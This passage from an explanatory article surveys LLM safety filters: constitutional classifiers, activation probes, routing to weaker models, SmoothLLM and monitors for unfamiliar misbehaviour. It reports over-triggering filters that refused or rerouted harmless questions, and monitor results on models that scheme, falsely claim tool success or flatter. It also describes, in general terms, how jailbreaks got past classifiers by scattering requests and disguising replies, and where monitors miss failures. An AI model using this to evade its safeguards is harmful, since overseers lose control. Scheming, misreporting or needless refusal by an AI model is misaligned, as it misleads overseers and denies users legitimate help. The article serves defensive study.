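where $t_{1:T}$ are the reply's tokens and $y$ is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The sum penalises wrong estimates at every position. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps to prevent overfitting.

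During training, the team gradually replaced each estimate with the highest so far, because a low estimate can't undo an earlier decision to stop. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, estimates of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 would end the reply at the second token.

### Two systems with different results

The best-known figures from Sharma and colleagues come from tests of two different versions. About 183 active participants attacked a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. The team estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

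None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's replies. When the replies had to match the unprotected model's detail, the best participant answered six questions across all the reports they submitted. Many of the highest-scoring replies were long and rambling or answered a milder version of the question, so these scores probably overstate the participants' success. But the prototype was far too strict for real use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

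On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model with its normal safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks the model would have answered, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest.

The second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless topics, and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, though refusals rose more on chemistry questions. This version was practical, but it was tested on a fixed set of attacks, and the thousands of hours of human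 testing were done on the first version.

In about 1.2% of attempts, the second version stopped the reply only after letting harmful information through.

Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, produced one universal jailbreak of the first-generation classifiers. The 2025 paper reports none, so it probably came from later testing.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why partial protection might be enough against a non-expert. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps, and an attacker completes each step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. An attacker who always gets full answers completes all 50 steps 7.7% of the time. One who has a 60% chance of a full answer at each step, and otherwise gets half the detail, succeeds about 0.0002% of the time. The model assumes that the steps are independent and that the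 attacker can't retry a failed step, so it greatly exaggerates the effect of losing some detail.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design. Some scattered a harmful request through a longer text. Others made the model disguise its reply so that it looked harmless when an output classifier checked it without the request. These disguises also made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%, but an attacker might find one that reduces accuracy less.

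The new version has an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the request. This made the disguises easier to detect but increased the computation the filters need by 50%.

To reduce compute, the team added a smaller classifier that checks everything and passes anything suspicious to the larger one. Frequent false alarms are acceptable at this stage because each one only triggers a second check. The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the two together used about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times as much compute as running the larger one on everything. With newer models and more efficient software, total compute fell by a factor of 5.4.

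#### Probes on activations

The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the guarded model's activations into a harm score. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

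Training a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole conversations. If two conversations open identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The team instead averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position $t$ the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

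in the loss. Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$, which the team set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can give the harmless opening a low score at almost no penalty, while a high score anywhere in a harmless conversation is costly.

On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The two made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the decision depends on both scores.

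#### Measured gains

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost of filters | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
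| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly uses much less computation. Cunningham and colleagues also compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of requests, so the fall in refusals is smaller than that comparison suggests. At 0.05%, a service with 10 million daily requests would still refuse 5,000 a day.

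The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The rewards and questions also changed between some of the tests. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the final system. For the two-classifier system, nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using considerable effort and automated tools.

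### Sending requests to a weaker model

A filter can send a request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began sending requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, when classifiers detected cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities by training another model on its replies. The user sees a notice and still gets an answer. At launch, this affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

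Routing flagged requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less disruptive, so a developer can set the filter to trigger more often. Routing reduces the danger only if the weaker model can't give the same harmful help.

Anthropic deliberately made the filters trigger on many requests that were probably harmless, and called this a safety margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to another model the day after launch. Anthropic had also planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing leading language models. After strong criticism, it dropped the secrecy within days and openly switched those users to Opus 4.8.

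An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak before Fable 5 launched, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could do the same, so the bypass had entered the safety margin but had not reached the abilities that made Fable 5 unusually dangerous.

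Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. As with the past-tense jailbreak, the developer could fix the weakness quickly once somebody had found it, but the 99% figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles unreported techniques.

Anthropic later made the biology filter less strict. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the filter still generally caught harmful requests, but did not publish how many it missed. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model because legitimate work in these fields, such as growing a pathogen to make a live vaccine,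 can look like weapons research.

By late 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* listed Opus 5 as the model that answers flagged questions on biology and on developing advanced language models, and Opus 4.8 as the one that answers those on offensive cybersecurity. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from either. The checks also cover files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user's question is harmless.

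### Randomised smoothing

Unlike classifiers, randomised smoothing doesn't need examples of what to block, because it relies on some attacks being fragile. It comes from work on image classifiers, where a program labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. If one label wins by a large enough margin, a proof shows that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the result.

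SmoothLLM, from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and has the chat model answer them all. A simple check classifies each reply as a refusal or a successful jailbreak. The system then returns one of the replies from the majority group.

This works well against attacks that add a computer-generated string to a request, because such strings often stop working after a few changes. If each altered copy has a chance $\alpha$ of breaking the attack, the majority of $N$ copies (with $N$ odd) breaks it with probability

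$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

For $\alpha = 0.8$, this is 94% with five copies and 99% with eleven.

The guarantee assumes that the attack fails once at least a certain number of its characters have changed. Under this assumption, the length of the string and the share of characters that the program alters determine $\alpha$. The proof doesn't show that any particular attack meets the assumption.

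Paraphrases generally don't meet this condition. A harmful question rephrased in the past tense still means the same thing after a few typos, so $\alpha$ is close to zero. Voting then makes the defence worse. If one altered copy breaks the attack 10% of the time, a majority vote over five copies breaks it less than 1% of the time.

Xu and colleagues list SmoothLLM among the defences that work with any model and need no fine-tuning, but that run the model several times for each request. SmoothLLM may also give ordinary users worse answers, since typos lowered the accuracy of every model in the Brittlebench study.

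### Monitors for unfamiliar failures

A monitor may also encounter misbehaviour that its developer never thought of. Existing monitors are hard to test for this because their training data already covers most known failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. They describe the resulting benchmark, MOOD, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*.

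Their basic monitor is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label conversations safe or unsafe. They added one or both of two detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is. One uses perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations finds the text hard to predict. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}$$

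where $h(x)$ is the list of activations for conversation $x$, $\mu$ is the average list for safe training conversations, and $\Sigma$ describes how those lists vary. A difference counts for more in a direction where safe conversations vary little. If they typically vary by 1 in one direction and by 5 in another, unrelated direction, a shift of 5 gives a distance of 5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

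The combined score is the guard model's score plus a multiple of the detector's score. The researchers chose the largest multiple that did not reduce detection of familiar failures, so they did not use unfamiliar failures to tune it.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations that each monitor caught, using a model with 9 billion parameters. Each monitor's threshold let it flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

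| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful replies | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False claims about using tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
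| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

Scheming here means that the model's reasoning showed it suspected a test and planned to do harm later. False claims about tools include the model saying that an action had succeeded when it had returned an error.

Feng and colleagues report that adding the Mahalanobis detector raised average detection from 39% to 45%, but these averages include the familiar failures. For the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure alone, detection rose from 31% to 38%, or to 39% with both detectors. The gain is useful, but the monitors still missed nearly all of the insecure code and deception about tools. Perplexity detects such cases poorly because only a few words in an otherwise ordinary conversation are unusual.

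A larger guard model also caught more, but adding detectors took less compute. A 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with detectors did at least as well as a guard model 20 times its size without detectors. Combining five guard models did not help because they made nearly the same mistakes.

More varied training data improved guard models' detection of only some kinds of failure. The researchers trained guard models on six of the seven kinds and tested them on the remaining one. This clearly improved detection of hidden tool use and scheming. For most other kinds, it did little better than pooling the results of guard models that had each trained on only one extra kind.

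Detectors of unusual text also flag harmless text. The guard model alone raised no false alarms on safe conversations translated into Swahili, but combined with the Mahalanobis detector, it flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6% without reducing the detection of failures. A developer can fix such a problem after noticing it, but until then, speakers of the next unfamiliar language would face the same false alarms.

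### Where filters fall short

Filters have worked best on narrow topics. Experts can list the steps involved in making a chemical weapon, and few ordinary users ask about them, so a filter can block nearly everything close to the topic. General misconduct has no distinctive subject matter to block. For example, an email that a model sends on a hidden attacker's instructions may look the same as one the user wanted. To recognise the failure, a monitor needs information about what the user asked for and where each instruction came from.

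Classifiers learn from examples too, so, like the chat model, they are less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Hidden State Guard, for example, did much worse against attacks that used several turns or translation than against other kinds. An attacker may also spread a task over several conversations that each look harmless. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to catch such attacks, but this reduces users' privacy.

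Filters and monitors don't protect an open-weight model from the person running it. Even if the developer publishes a filter with the model, anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out. Removing refusal training takes some further work, such as fine-tuning, because its effects are in the model's weights.
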